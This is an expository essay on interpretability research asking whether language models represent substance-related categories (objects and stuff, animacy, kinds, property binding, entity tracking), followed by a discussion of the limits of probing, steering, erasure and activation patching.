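Someone reading a story about a lorry crossing a bridge assumes that the lorry is one thing, that it can be red or overloaded, and that it is still the same lorry on the far bank. Philosophers group these ideas under the term "substance". No single experiment on language models tests all of them, but researchers have studied them separately, usually without using the term.

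### Categories read from answers

The simplest method is to ask a model what there is. In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) did this with an early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5. They asked indirect questions, such as how a monkey differs from a hammer, because when asked directly for its most general categories, ChatGPT listed some from the philosophical literature that it didn't necessarily use elsewhere. ChatGPT replied that a monkey is a living organism and a hammer an inanimate object, and they used these terms in further questions. They kept the categories that recurred across conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy.

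ChatGPT's hierarchy looks fairly traditional. It divides concrete entities into objects, such as birds and stones, and occurrences, such as a bird's flight past a window. ChatGPT also separated the features of one thing ("my apple is round") from the characteristics of a kind ("apples are round"). It treated a person and the life that person experiences as two entities. Köhler and Neuhaus take this as a sign of endurantism, the view that a thing is wholly present at every moment of its existence. Perdurantists hold that a thing extends through time as a road extends through space, so only part of it exists at any moment.

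The evidence for endurantism is weak, partly because English has separate words for a person and a life, and perdurantists also use them differently. ChatGPT's answers also varied. It classed a shadow as a concrete entity in one conversation and denied this in another. In a single session, it said that national flags have both physical and abstract characteristics, then that a flag is physical and not abstract.

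Köhler and Neuhaus's hierarchy describes what ChatGPT wrote, because they count a text as committed to a kind of entity if it logically entails that such entities exist. They don't conclude that ChatGPT itself has these categories, and they go further by calling it a category mistake to credit a language model with any conception of the world. They examined only ChatGPT's answers, which can't establish that claim. The contradictions are weak evidence too, since many people would also hesitate over whether a shadow is a thing.

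### Objects and stuff

Tikhonov, Bylinina and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding*, compared the internal representations of three systems to study individuation, which means telling objects from stuff and one object from several. Each system turns a phrase into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. SBERT and FastText had learned only from text, while CLIP had learned from both pictures and text.

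People track three or four objects individually but only estimate larger numbers, so the difference between two apples and three is more striking to them than the difference between nine and ten. Tikhonov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models by comparing the embeddings of phrases from "2 apples" to "10 apples" for 28,521 nouns. CLIP came closest to the human pattern. SBERT separated two from every other number but was less orderly beyond that, and FastText put any two numbers far apart.

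They then gave each noun a score,

I = Σ s(n, n+1) / (10 · s(2, 3)), summed from n = 3 to n = 10,

where s is the similarity between the embeddings for two quantities. Suppose that s(2, 3) is 0.90. If every later similarity is 0.95, the score is 0.84, and if every later similarity is also 0.90, the score is 0.80. The score is therefore higher when larger numbers blur together. Tikhonov and colleagues treated a higher average score as a sign that a class of nouns is more object-like. The rankings from CLIP and SBERT resembled scales that linguists and psychologists had proposed, which run from liquids and other stuff up to people. CLIP put animals at the top with people, and SBERT put them in the middle. FastText nearly reversed the scale, with substances among the most object-like classes.

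However, the score is hard to interpret. Tikhonov and colleagues also suggest that the difference between five and six people should be greater than that between five and six apples, because people are clearer individuals. But a greater difference means lower similarity and a lower score, so people would count as less object-like than apples.

Tikhonov and colleagues put every noun into a phrase like "7 rices", which is bad English by the grammatical tests they list. A low score for substances could therefore reflect the odd grammar rather than anything about the substances. CLIP did better than SBERT, but this doesn't show that pictures made the difference, because the two systems also differ in other ways.

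The closest recent work is *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). A plural feature would be active for "dogs" but not for "dog" or "water", so it would not separate objects from stuff. Jing and colleagues searched for features of count and mass nouns, but their method favored features tied to wording.

Nouns whose grammar doesn't match the things they name could help to test whether a model represents the things or only the grammar. *A dependently-typed calculus of event telicity and culminativity* (2025), a work of formal semantics, points out that "furniture" is a mass noun although furniture comes in natural units, and that "fence" is a count noun although fences have no clear units. The fencing around a square field could be counted as one fence or four.

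| | Clear units | No clear units |
|---|---|---|
| Count noun | dog | fence |
| Mass noun | furniture | water |

An experimenter could build a difference vector from pairs like "dog" and "water" and apply it to "furniture", which is a mass noun like "water" but refers to objects. The vector should group "furniture" with "water" if it tracks grammar and with "dog" if it tracks objects. Questions with the word "more" could test whether the model uses the distinction, because more water means a greater amount, but more furniture can mean a greater number of pieces. If erasing the vector changed a model's answer to whether five stools or two wardrobes are more furniture, the vector would serve some of the same function as the human distinction.

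### Agents and inanimate causes

People also divide things into the living and the lifeless. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched four models for a circuit that handles animacy. They used pairs of openings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", where a living thing such as "engineer" is likely to come next, and "The bridge was flooded by the", where a lifeless one such as "storm" is likely. They generated 20,000 such pairs and kept the 16,305 that another model judged plausible. In 9,532 of those, the noun and verb were single tokens in all four models.

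For each opening, the researchers took the average logit of a few hundred animate nouns and subtracted the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. A model passed a pair if the difference was positive for the engineer opening and negative for the storm opening. The four models passed 45 to 50 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The circuits explain only the pairs the models passed, which leaves out at least half of them.

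To find a circuit, Punzo and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. They then copied the most important connections from the engineer run into the storm run, adding more until they had closed at least 85 per cent of the gap between the two runs. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74 per cent of its connections. GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7 and 13 per cent, which is a lot for a circuit. Disabling only the 20 highest-ranked connections in the full model reduced the same measure to below 10 per cent in all four models, while disabling other sets of 20 did no comparable damage.

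They also tested the circuits on new sentences from BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs, and on new answers that were names instead of common nouns. The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets.

| Model | New sentences, same nouns (%) | Same sentences, names (%) | New sentences, names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95 (85) | 69 (100) | 5 (86) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 (92) | 83 (100) | 47 (84) |
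| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 (89) | 89 (100) | 17 (94) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33 (84) | 79 (100) | 52 (94) |

Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits capture part of how the models handle animacy and that other components handle the rest. The first and last columns may not show that the circuits capture even part of it. The correct word in the BLiMP sentences is animate, as in "Amanda was respected by some waitresses", so a circuit that always favoured animate nouns would do well in the first column without distinguishing them from inanimate ones. Similarly, always favouring inanimate names would explain why GPT-2's circuit got only 5 per cent right in the last column, far worse than guessing.

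The choice of nouns also limits what the circuits can show. All the animate nouns were words for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", because Punzo and colleagues wanted to contrast intentional agents with inanimate causes. Other living things, such as dogs and oaks, were in neither group. The inanimate nouns included words for events and states as well as artefacts and substances, so the circuits do not distinguish things from events or states. The circuits are closer to the category of cause, since they help a model predict whether a person or something else caused an event.

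The contrast also seems to start with the verbs. "Inspected" and "flooded" belong to two groups of verbs that were already distinct before the first layer, where a token's hidden state does not yet depend on the words around it. The models could therefore start from a selectional restriction they had learned for each verb.

Stories can test whether animacy belongs to a word or to a particular thing. In a 2006 experiment, Nieuwland and Van Berkum played people stories such as one in which an apple pie chats with a granny about recipes. They measured the N400, a brain response that increases when a word makes little sense. The response to the pie was high at first, but by the third mention it was close to the response to a human character. The listeners had accepted that this particular pie was animate, though pies in general are not.

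Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, asked seven models to rate their surprise at these stories from 0 to 30. The ratings for objects that behaved like people also began high and then fell, but the difference from human characters stopped being significant only in the largest models. This would be expected if those models could assign an individual a property that things of its kind don't usually have. But a rating is itself an answer the model generates, and may not reflect how the model processed the story. The probabilities a model assigns to words are better evidence, and Punzo and colleagues cite earlier work by Hanna and colleagues that found models were sensitive to context when a story made an inanimate thing animate.

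### Kinds and what their members inherit

A kind such as dog, which Aristotle called a secondary substance, supports inferences. Someone who learns that dogs have a certain hormone will expect corgis to have it too. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) tested whether models make such inferences by asking, for example, whether corgis are daxable given that dogs are. The properties were invented so that a model could not have learned from its training text which animals have them.

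Psychologists disagree about how people make such inferences. People may store a taxonomy in which corgis are classed as dogs, or they may judge how similar corgis are to dogs. In 1998, Sloman found that people extend a property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agree that both are birds. If they relied only on a taxonomy, they would extend the property to both equally.

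Rodriguez and colleagues used 4,032 pairs of categories. Half paired a kind with one of its members, and the rest paired a kind with a non-member, which was sometimes similar to the kind and sometimes not. The non-members for "bird" included "bee" and "cabinet". They measured similarity in two ways, one of which was based on people's choices of the odd one out among three things.

The four models' answers followed the taxonomy in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. They also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 on the measure based on people's choices. Some correlation would arise even in a model that used only a taxonomy, because members usually resemble their kind more than non-members do. But the models were also more likely to answer "yes" for similar items than for dissimilar ones within each group, members and non-members.

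They then looked for a part of the hidden state that carries the answer to "is B a kind of A?" Their method learns a rotation of the hidden state, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the model's run on one question into its run on another, and checks whether the answer changes as the taxonomy predicts. A rotation is much more restricted than the arbitrary maps that let Sutter and colleagues fit almost any algorithm to a network. The best interventions worked in 80 to 85 per cent of cases in the set based on people's judgements, but in 63 to 67 per cent when applied only to dissimilar members, such as penguins, and similar non-members, such as bees.

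Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models. The fall alone does not prove this, because the models made more errors on these pairs even without an intervention. But a subspace that tracked only similarity would have failed on most of them, so the one they found must carry some information about kinds. A mixture would be compatible with the acquisition view, since people's inferences also depend on both taxonomy and similarity. Sloman did not test people on non-members such as bats, so it is unclear how closely the models' mixture matches people's.

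These questions don't separate kinds from properties. If brown things are daxable, brown dogs are daxable too, although "brown thing" is not a kind in Aristotle's sense. The difference appears in inferences from one member to another. If one dog has an unusual hormone, other dogs probably have it, but finding the hormone in one brown thing is no reason to expect it in others. If a model made the first inference and not the second, and the same subspace influenced both answers, this would be better evidence that the model represents kinds.

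Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes on three models to tell apart synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general words, as "animal" is to "dog"), hyponyms (more specific words, as "beagle" is to "dog") and unrelated pairs. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the best accuracy was 0.98 for antonyms, 0.84 for hyponyms, 0.75 for hypernyms and 0.74 for synonyms.

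Swapping the two words in a sentence turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair. A probe that had learned the direction of the relation should be as accurate after the swap. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for the original hypernym pairs, but from 0.89 to 0.65 for the original hyponym pairs. The probe had learned something about direction but also relied on something else, perhaps how general each word is on its own. About a third of the pairs were verbs or adjectives, so the relation covers cases like "stroll" and "walk" as well as kinds of thing.

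In 2024, Park and colleagues had described the hierarchy of concepts geometrically. As Diera and Scherp summarise the work, categories form shapes such as simplices, the family that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron, and hierarchical relations correspond to right angles between vectors. A small example shows how this might work. Let "animal" be the vector (2, 0, 0), "dog" (2, 1, 0) and "cat" (2, 0, 1). The step from "cat" to "dog" is (0, 1, −1), and its product with the vector for "animal" is

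(0, 1, −1)·(2, 0, 0) = 0.

The step is at right angles to "animal", which would be a convenient way to store a taxonomy because a model could move from one species to another without changing how strongly it represents the thing as an animal. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.016 for d = 4,000. The angles are therefore informative only if they are closer to 90 degrees than those between unrelated concepts.

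### Properties and their bearers

When a text mentions a brown dog and a black cat, a model has to keep track of which colour belongs to which animal. Researchers call this the binding problem. They usually study it with stories about boxes, such as one in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock.

In 2024, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model gives the members of each pair a shared tag, which they called a binding ID. In a simplified form, the hidden states are

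h(Box R) = r + b₀ and h(rabbit) = a + b₀,

h(Box S) = s + b₁ and h(sock) = c + b₁.

Here r, a, s and c each represent a word, and b₀ and b₁ are the tags. To identify what is in Box R, the model searches for an object with the tag b₀.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test of this idea. The experimenter estimates the two tags by averaging hidden states over many prompts, then takes the hidden state for the name in the question, subtracts one tag and adds the other. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now give the other entity's attribute. The experimenter estimates the tags from half of the names and tests them on the other half, so the intervention cannot succeed just by carrying information about particular names.

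Binding involves more than one tag per pair. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), earlier studies found that models gather information about a group of entities at the group's last token, where later tokens can retrieve it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Mixing Mechanisms* found that models bind in at least three ways, in a mixture that changes with the context.

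Even a perfect system of tags would not show which member of a pair is the bearer and which is the property, because both members share the same tag. A rabbit isn't a property of the box it is in, so the box stories test whether a model can associate one thing with another. An experimenter could compare "Fido is brown" with "Fido is with Rex". The same tags might bind both pairs, but only in the first is one member a property of the other. If another part of the hidden state marked Fido as the bearer in the first sentence and treated Fido and Rex alike in the second, that part would come much closer to the category of substance.

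### A persisting thing and a repeated name

In another traditional sense, a substance is something that stays the same thing while it changes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how models keep track of objects that move during a story. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Someone then swaps the contents of R and S, and the model has to identify what Box R now contains.

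Oh and Demberg found evidence that four models from the Gemma and Llama families leave their record of the boxes' original contents alone when they read about the swap and take it into account only when asked a question, rather than working out the new contents of every box immediately. Patching hidden states at the last token before the answer had a stronger effect than patching them at the end of the sentence about the swap. The word "sock" influenced the answer directly from its original place in the text, not through an updated representation of Box R.

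They traced the procedure to circuits of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The circuits contained 4 to 11 per cent of each model's heads. Their accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, compared with 0.71 to 1.00 for the full models and at most 0.38 for random sets of heads.

In Gemma 2 9B, one group of heads acted as a pointer. Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention pattern, which determines which tokens they take information from, from a story in which the answer was in the first position. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the object in the first position of the original story, by 6.79. In a control where the two stories differed only in their objects, the logit of the other story's object rose by just 0.26. Changing the tag that the heads searched for made them switch to the other pair in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for a change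 in a random direction. The same change had little effect in the other three models, although changing the tags on the boxes and objects did redirect the heads in the two Llama models. The models may therefore use the same general procedure but differ in the details.

Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using longer stories, in which objects are put into, taken out of and moved between seven boxes. They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at the last token before the answer. The probes classified whether an object was in the box named in the question with nearly 0.9 accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But their accuracy at identifying which box an object was in stayed below 0.3 for objects mentioned in the story. The model had apparently computed the contents of one box and had no linearly readable record of the others.

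These models seem to look back to where the word "rabbit" first occurred, rather than keep a single state and update it as the rabbit moves. They can still answer correctly, as a person can by rereading old notes when asked, but this procedure makes it easy to confuse a thing with its name.

Tang and colleagues found such a confusion in how the models handle removal. When someone removes a jar from a box, CodeLlama marks both the word "jar" and the number of the box. Erasing the mark on the word made the model list the jar again, but erasing the mark on the number did not. The model therefore relied on a mark that records that the jar is gone but not which box it was in. In the original stories, no two objects had the same name, so this shortcut never caused an error.

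They then wrote stories in which the mark should cause errors. In one type, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the pill from Box 3's contents in 56 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27 per cent. Erasing the mark at the best layer corrected about three quarters of these errors. When someone removed a peach and then put it into another box, CodeLlama omitted it in 62 per cent of cases, but Llama did so in only 1 per cent.

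The wording of the pill stories may have contributed to the errors. They call both objects "the pill", which suggests there is only one, so a human reader might wonder how it can be in two boxes. "A pill" and "another pill" would have been clearer. But the intervention's success is good evidence that the mark caused many of the errors. Both models also answered without reasoning first, and they date from 2023 or 2024.

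The pill stories involve two things with one name. Two other sorts of story would help to show whether a model tracks things or names:

| Story | If the model tracks things | If the model tracks names |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes one of two pills | One pill is left | No pill is left |
| A puppy moves into a kennel, grows up and is now a dog | There is one animal in the kennel | There are a puppy and a dog in the kennel |
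| Ann and Ben swap two coins that look alike | Ben has the coin that was Ann's | Nothing has changed |

In the coin story, the two coins have the same name and the same visible properties, so a model can follow the swap only by keeping track of each coin. An experimenter could add that Ann's coin was a gift from her grandmother and ask who has the gift now. A correct answer would rule out that the model is only matching a repeated name. It would not rule out that the model represents a connected series of coin stages, just as the linguist could not rule out rabbit stages.

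The rabbit and the sock in the box experiments also only change places, whereas philosophers have mostly had other changes in mind, such as a substance like Fido going from hot to cold. Which changes a thing can survive depends on its kind. A dog that gets wet is still the same dog, but a table that burns to ash is no longer a table, even if every particle of it is still in the room. A model with the human category should answer that the dog's owner still has a dog and that the table's owner no longer has a table. If a direction for kinds influenced those answers, the experiment would connect two of the ideas behind "substance" that researchers have so far tested separately.

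## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

If a probe identifies the correct cause from a model's hidden states but the model answers wrongly, the model may have the information and not use it. Alternatively, the probe may have read something other than the cause, or worked out the answer itself. The model may also use the information but still answer wrongly because it is biased towards "yes".

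### Information that nothing uses

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. One recorded whether an event was impossible, and later layers used only the other. A probe could then identify impossible events perfectly, even though the first number had no effect on the model's output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a case of this kind. Real hidden states have so many dimensions that some linear map may well pick out a simple fact about the world that the rest of the network ignores.

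*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for probing, which relies on what a state correlates with rather than what it does. Interventions such as the edited Othello boards can partly compensate for this limitation.

### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property while the model performs a task.

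- *Information*: the states carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: a state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding illustrates the last criterion with an imagined error. A model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if some internal state can misrepresent a noun as a verb and later layers then process it as a verb.

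Information alone can't support such an explanation. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone in prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the error is apparent only from how the person uses them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. It also prefers an account that doesn't depend on a particular task. Harding herself treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition.

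The criteria help explain why, in Ding and Zhang's study, a probe nearly always recovered the correct answer to causal questions while the models' own answers were close to guessing. The models' states clearly carried some information, although it may have been about the order of the names rather than the direction of causation. The yes-or-no answers provide no evidence that the models used it. But one model nearly always chose the correct arrow, so it may have used the information for that task and not for the yes-or-no questions.

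The probe was usually right when the model answered wrongly. If the probe was reading causal direction, the model had represented it correctly in those cases, and the error must have arisen later in the computation. Experimenters could test this by editing the model's internal state to represent the opposite direction, then checking whether the model chose the opposite arrow.

### When a readable state counts as a world model

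Three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT later proposed a stricter definition. Li and colleagues start with a world w, which reaches the network only through some observation α(w), such as a text. The early layers f₁ turn the text into a hidden state h = f₁(α(w)). The state contains a world model if

g(h) = φ(w),

where φ gives a simplified description of the world, such as which of two things causes the other, and g reads the same description from the hidden state. Researchers must choose both functions from classes of simple functions that they fix in advance. Otherwise any state would qualify, much as an unrestricted alignment map can match almost any network to any algorithm.

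Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same description. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so we may learn little about a network by finding such a map in its hidden states. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function of the output gives the description. If engineers train a network to classify the sentiment of reviews, we should expect its hidden states to contain sentiment.

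Li and colleagues treat causal influence as a separate condition. Let f₂ be the later layers and let s pick out one aspect of the output. The world model is causal if, for some function k,

s(f₂(h)) = k(g(h)).

One example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, though the neuron did not determine each character.

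Ding and Zhang's probe is linear, so it meets the simplicity requirement. To check whether the information was learned, one would train a linear classifier on the words of each prompt and their positions. If this classifier did as well as the probe, the information was already in the input. Even if it did worse, the hidden state could still track something shallow, such as whether two unfamiliar names come in the same order in the statement and the question. This is not a linear function of the words, so a state that tracked only name order would pass the test.

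On the CLadder questions, the models' yes-or-no answers didn't reveal the correct direction, so the emergence condition may, oddly, count this information as emergent because the models did badly. It would not count the same information as emergent on the control prompts, which the 14-billion-parameter model always answered correctly.

### Readable early, with little effect

If models learned to use information soon after it became readable, a successful probe would at least be a good sign that the model used what the probe read. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether they do in six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four kinds of task included ignoring distracting cues and overriding a prior expectation.

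Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the target and how well the model's own scores for the possible answers distinguished the cases. Both measurements use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model can have a high AUROC and still have low accuracy. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 whenever "yes" is correct and 0.7 whenever "no" is correct. It always answers "yes", so it is right half the time if both answers are equally common, yet its AUROC is 1. The information is in the output probabilities, but a bias towards "yes" keeps it from changing the answers. Two of Ding and Zhang's models answered "yes" to every question that contradicted common sense, so their accuracy alone can't show that they ignored the causal direction.

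The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 for every model size from step 1,000 onward. The output's AUROC improved much later. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, while in the 1-billion-parameter model it levelled off near 0.71.

To test for causal influence, Xun added the probe's direction to the hidden state and measured the change in the answer score, which is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit of any other token. The effect e was then compared with the effects of random pushes of the same length:

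z = (e − mean of random effects) / standard deviation of random effects.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, z was below −2, meaning the push made the correct answer less likely. The only significant positive effect (z = 2.49) appeared at step 8,000 in the largest model and was gone by step 16,000. A smaller replication with two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

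Steering had no significant effect in any fully trained model, although the paper's subtitle describes representations as becoming readable "before they become causal". The exceptions may also mean little, since about two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance. The same push was also not equally strong throughout training. In the largest model, the typical component of the hidden state along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so a push of length 1 went from about 26 times that component to about half of it. The final push may therefore have been too weak, and the best reply to this worry is Xun's report that other strengths made no difference either.

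A different doubt is that the target may have been easy to read from the prompt itself, since the probes were near-perfect at step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to learn. A linear classifier trained on the prompt's words would show whether the information met Li and colleagues' condition for having been learned.

Xun's results make it less surprising that a probe succeeds while a model answers wrongly, but they don't show that the models ignored the information. The best direction for reading a property may be useless for changing it. Suppose that c records the direction of causation, n records something irrelevant, and the hidden state is

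h = (c + n, n).

A probe with weights (1, −1) reads c perfectly from the state (c + n, n), because (c + n) − n = c. Suppose the later layers add the two numbers and get c + 2n. This sum depends on c, but pushing the state along (1, −1) doesn't change it, since the increase in one number cancels the decrease in the other. A difference vector built from pairs with the same n would point along (1, 0), and pushing in that direction would change the sum. Xun accepts that the study tests whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing, not whether steering can work at all.

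### Taking the direction from the output

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid this mismatch by doing without a probe. For the sentence "The key … on the table", a model prefers "is". To make it treat the subject as plural, they compute how the hidden state would have to change to raise the logit of "are" relative to that of "is", then move the state that way in small steps. At the last layer, the best direction is simply the difference between the output weights of the two words,

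d = w(are) − w(is).

A step of length ε along d widens the gap between the logits of "are" and "is" by ε‖d‖, the most that any step of that length can. A step chosen only to raise the logit of "are" might not widen the gap, because it could raise the logit of "is" even more.

Khorasani and colleagues score an intervention on completeness (whether the property changed as intended) and selectivity (whether other properties stayed the same). They combine the two with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower score, so an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 gets 0.64. They report better combined scores than earlier methods on two collections of grammatical tests, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

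This is an efficient way to control a model, but it is weaker evidence about representation. It could correct a "no" to a "yes" after a causal question whether or not the hidden state contained the direction of causation. To show that an edit had changed a representation of the cause, a researcher would have to check answers that the edit didn't target. For example, after an edit towards "ear shape affects tar deposits", the model should also recommend changing people's ears to reduce the deposits.

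### Separate circuits for a concept and the next word

Information may also have little effect on a model's answer because different parts of the model produce the information and the answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark. The model may represent the remark as toxic and still continue the report with a harmless word such as "removed".

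Palit and colleagues traced both processes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They replaced one of the main components of each layer with a transcoder, a network that reproduces the component's output using sparse features, so that they could trace which features contributed to a given number. Researchers normally trace the logit of the next word, but this team also traced the score of a linear probe, which gave them two graphs of features for each prompt. They then removed features that appeared in one graph, the other or both. The table gives the results for two of their four concepts in Gemma.

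| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed (%) | Truthfulness score | Next word changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100 | 41.8 | 100 |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38 | 2.9 | 67 |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms encode a concept and generate text. Part of this separation follows from the method, because any feature found only in the probe's graph had already been classed as unimportant for the next word during tracing. The features in both graphs are more informative. Removing them lowered the probe's toxicity score about as much as removing the features found only in the probe's graph, and lowered its truthfulness score about three times as much. In Llama, removing the features found only in the probe's graph had almost no effect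 on the truthfulness score.

The study did not test modality or causation. Judging whether a causal claim is true seems closer to truthfulness than to toxicity, so the concept and the answer probably depend on many of the same features. If a probe reads the correct cause while the model answers wrongly, the same method could show where the computations behind the probe's score and the answer diverge. If the probe's score depends mostly on features outside the answer's graph, the model represents the correct cause in features that contribute little to its answer. If the score and the answer share most of their features, the error probably has another source, such as a bias towards "yes".

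### What interventions support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three kinds of question to interpretability. Probing tests whether a hidden state and a property are associated, which is an observational question. Erasure, steering and patching test what happens to the output when someone changes the state, which is an interventional question. A claim about why a model gave a particular wrong answer is counterfactual, because it concerns what the model would have done on that prompt if the state had been different. Unlike a historical event, a network can be rerun on the same prompt, but researchers still have to decide what else to hold fixed.

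A successful patch or steering vector shows that changing part of the model's state is sufficient to change the output under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that this part is necessary, because another pathway could produce the same output. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether restoring a component restores a behaviour and whether disrupting it removes the behaviour. They describe steering as identifying a "control handle", which may affect several concepts at once or work through a shortcut.

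They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, such as a claim that a circuit is "the" mechanism when the evidence showed only that the circuit works. They attribute this mostly to unsettled terminology. The audit was a pilot study, and they had to guess how strongly readers take words like "encodes".

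### Erasure and what goes with it

Even if erasing a direction for causes makes a model's causal answers worse, and erasing random directions does not, the model may have needed something else that lay partly along that direction. Suppose the state marks causes along (1, 0) and negation along (0.6, 0.8). Erasing (1, 0) reduces the mark for negation to (0, 0.8) and removes 36 per cent of its squared length. The model might then get causal questions wrong because it fails to account for the word "not".

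Erasure can also remove too little. A common procedure is to train a linear probe, erase its direction, and repeat on what remains until linear probes fail. Information that a non-linear probe could read may survive, so unchanged answers would not prove that the model ignores the property. Each round may also damage something else, because it removes another direction. Khorasani and colleagues' selectivity score is a suitable check for such damage. For causality, the score could include questions about negation and the order of events, which the erasure should not affect.

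### Steering into states that never occur

Steering can push a hidden state to values that ordinary text would not produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention do this, and that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Lepori and colleagues multiplied their modal vectors by 5. This is harmless if later layers treat the new state as they would a natural one, but it can also activate pathways that are usually inactive. The output then changes for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

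Even a small change to a model's state can produce an unnatural one if the natural states lie on a curve. The network that learned to add numbers like hours on a clock represented them as angles, so its states lay on a circle. A straight path between the opposite points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) goes through the centre, (0, 0), which represents no number. A path around the circle goes through (0, 1), which represents a number. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the usual steering method, which adds a vector and so follows the straight path, with one that keeps the state on the curve.

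For modality, one could check whether the steered state resembles the states that real sentences about improbable events produce. If it is far from all of them, strange continuations are weak evidence of how the model represents impossible events.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching uses states from a real run, but copying only part of a state can create a combination that never occurs. Makelov and colleagues built a small network to demonstrate the danger in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

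2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third actually affects the output.

An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. A researcher patches in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with the input 3. The state becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3. The patch worked only by activating the dormant second unit, though it looks as if it found where the network stores its input. Patching both of the first two units completely would have given (3, 0, 1) and left the output at 1.

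This comparison also works in language models. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Makelov and colleagues found that patching along one direction in a component reduced a model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole component increased it by 8 per cent. Another check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patch along the rest. In the toy network that leaves (0, 1, 0), and since the second unit is zero in both runs, the effect disappears.

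Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), they also disputed how common the problem is in practice. Whole-state patching doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it also copies any leaning towards "yes" or "no". This may explain Ding and Zhang's result at the last layer.

### Three sources of a successful probe

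Even before any intervention, a probe's success can have different explanations. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a study of whether models represent options they don't choose, distinguishes three. The hidden state may encode the relation, the model may compute it at the time, or the decoder, here the probe, may have learned to reconstruct it from other information.

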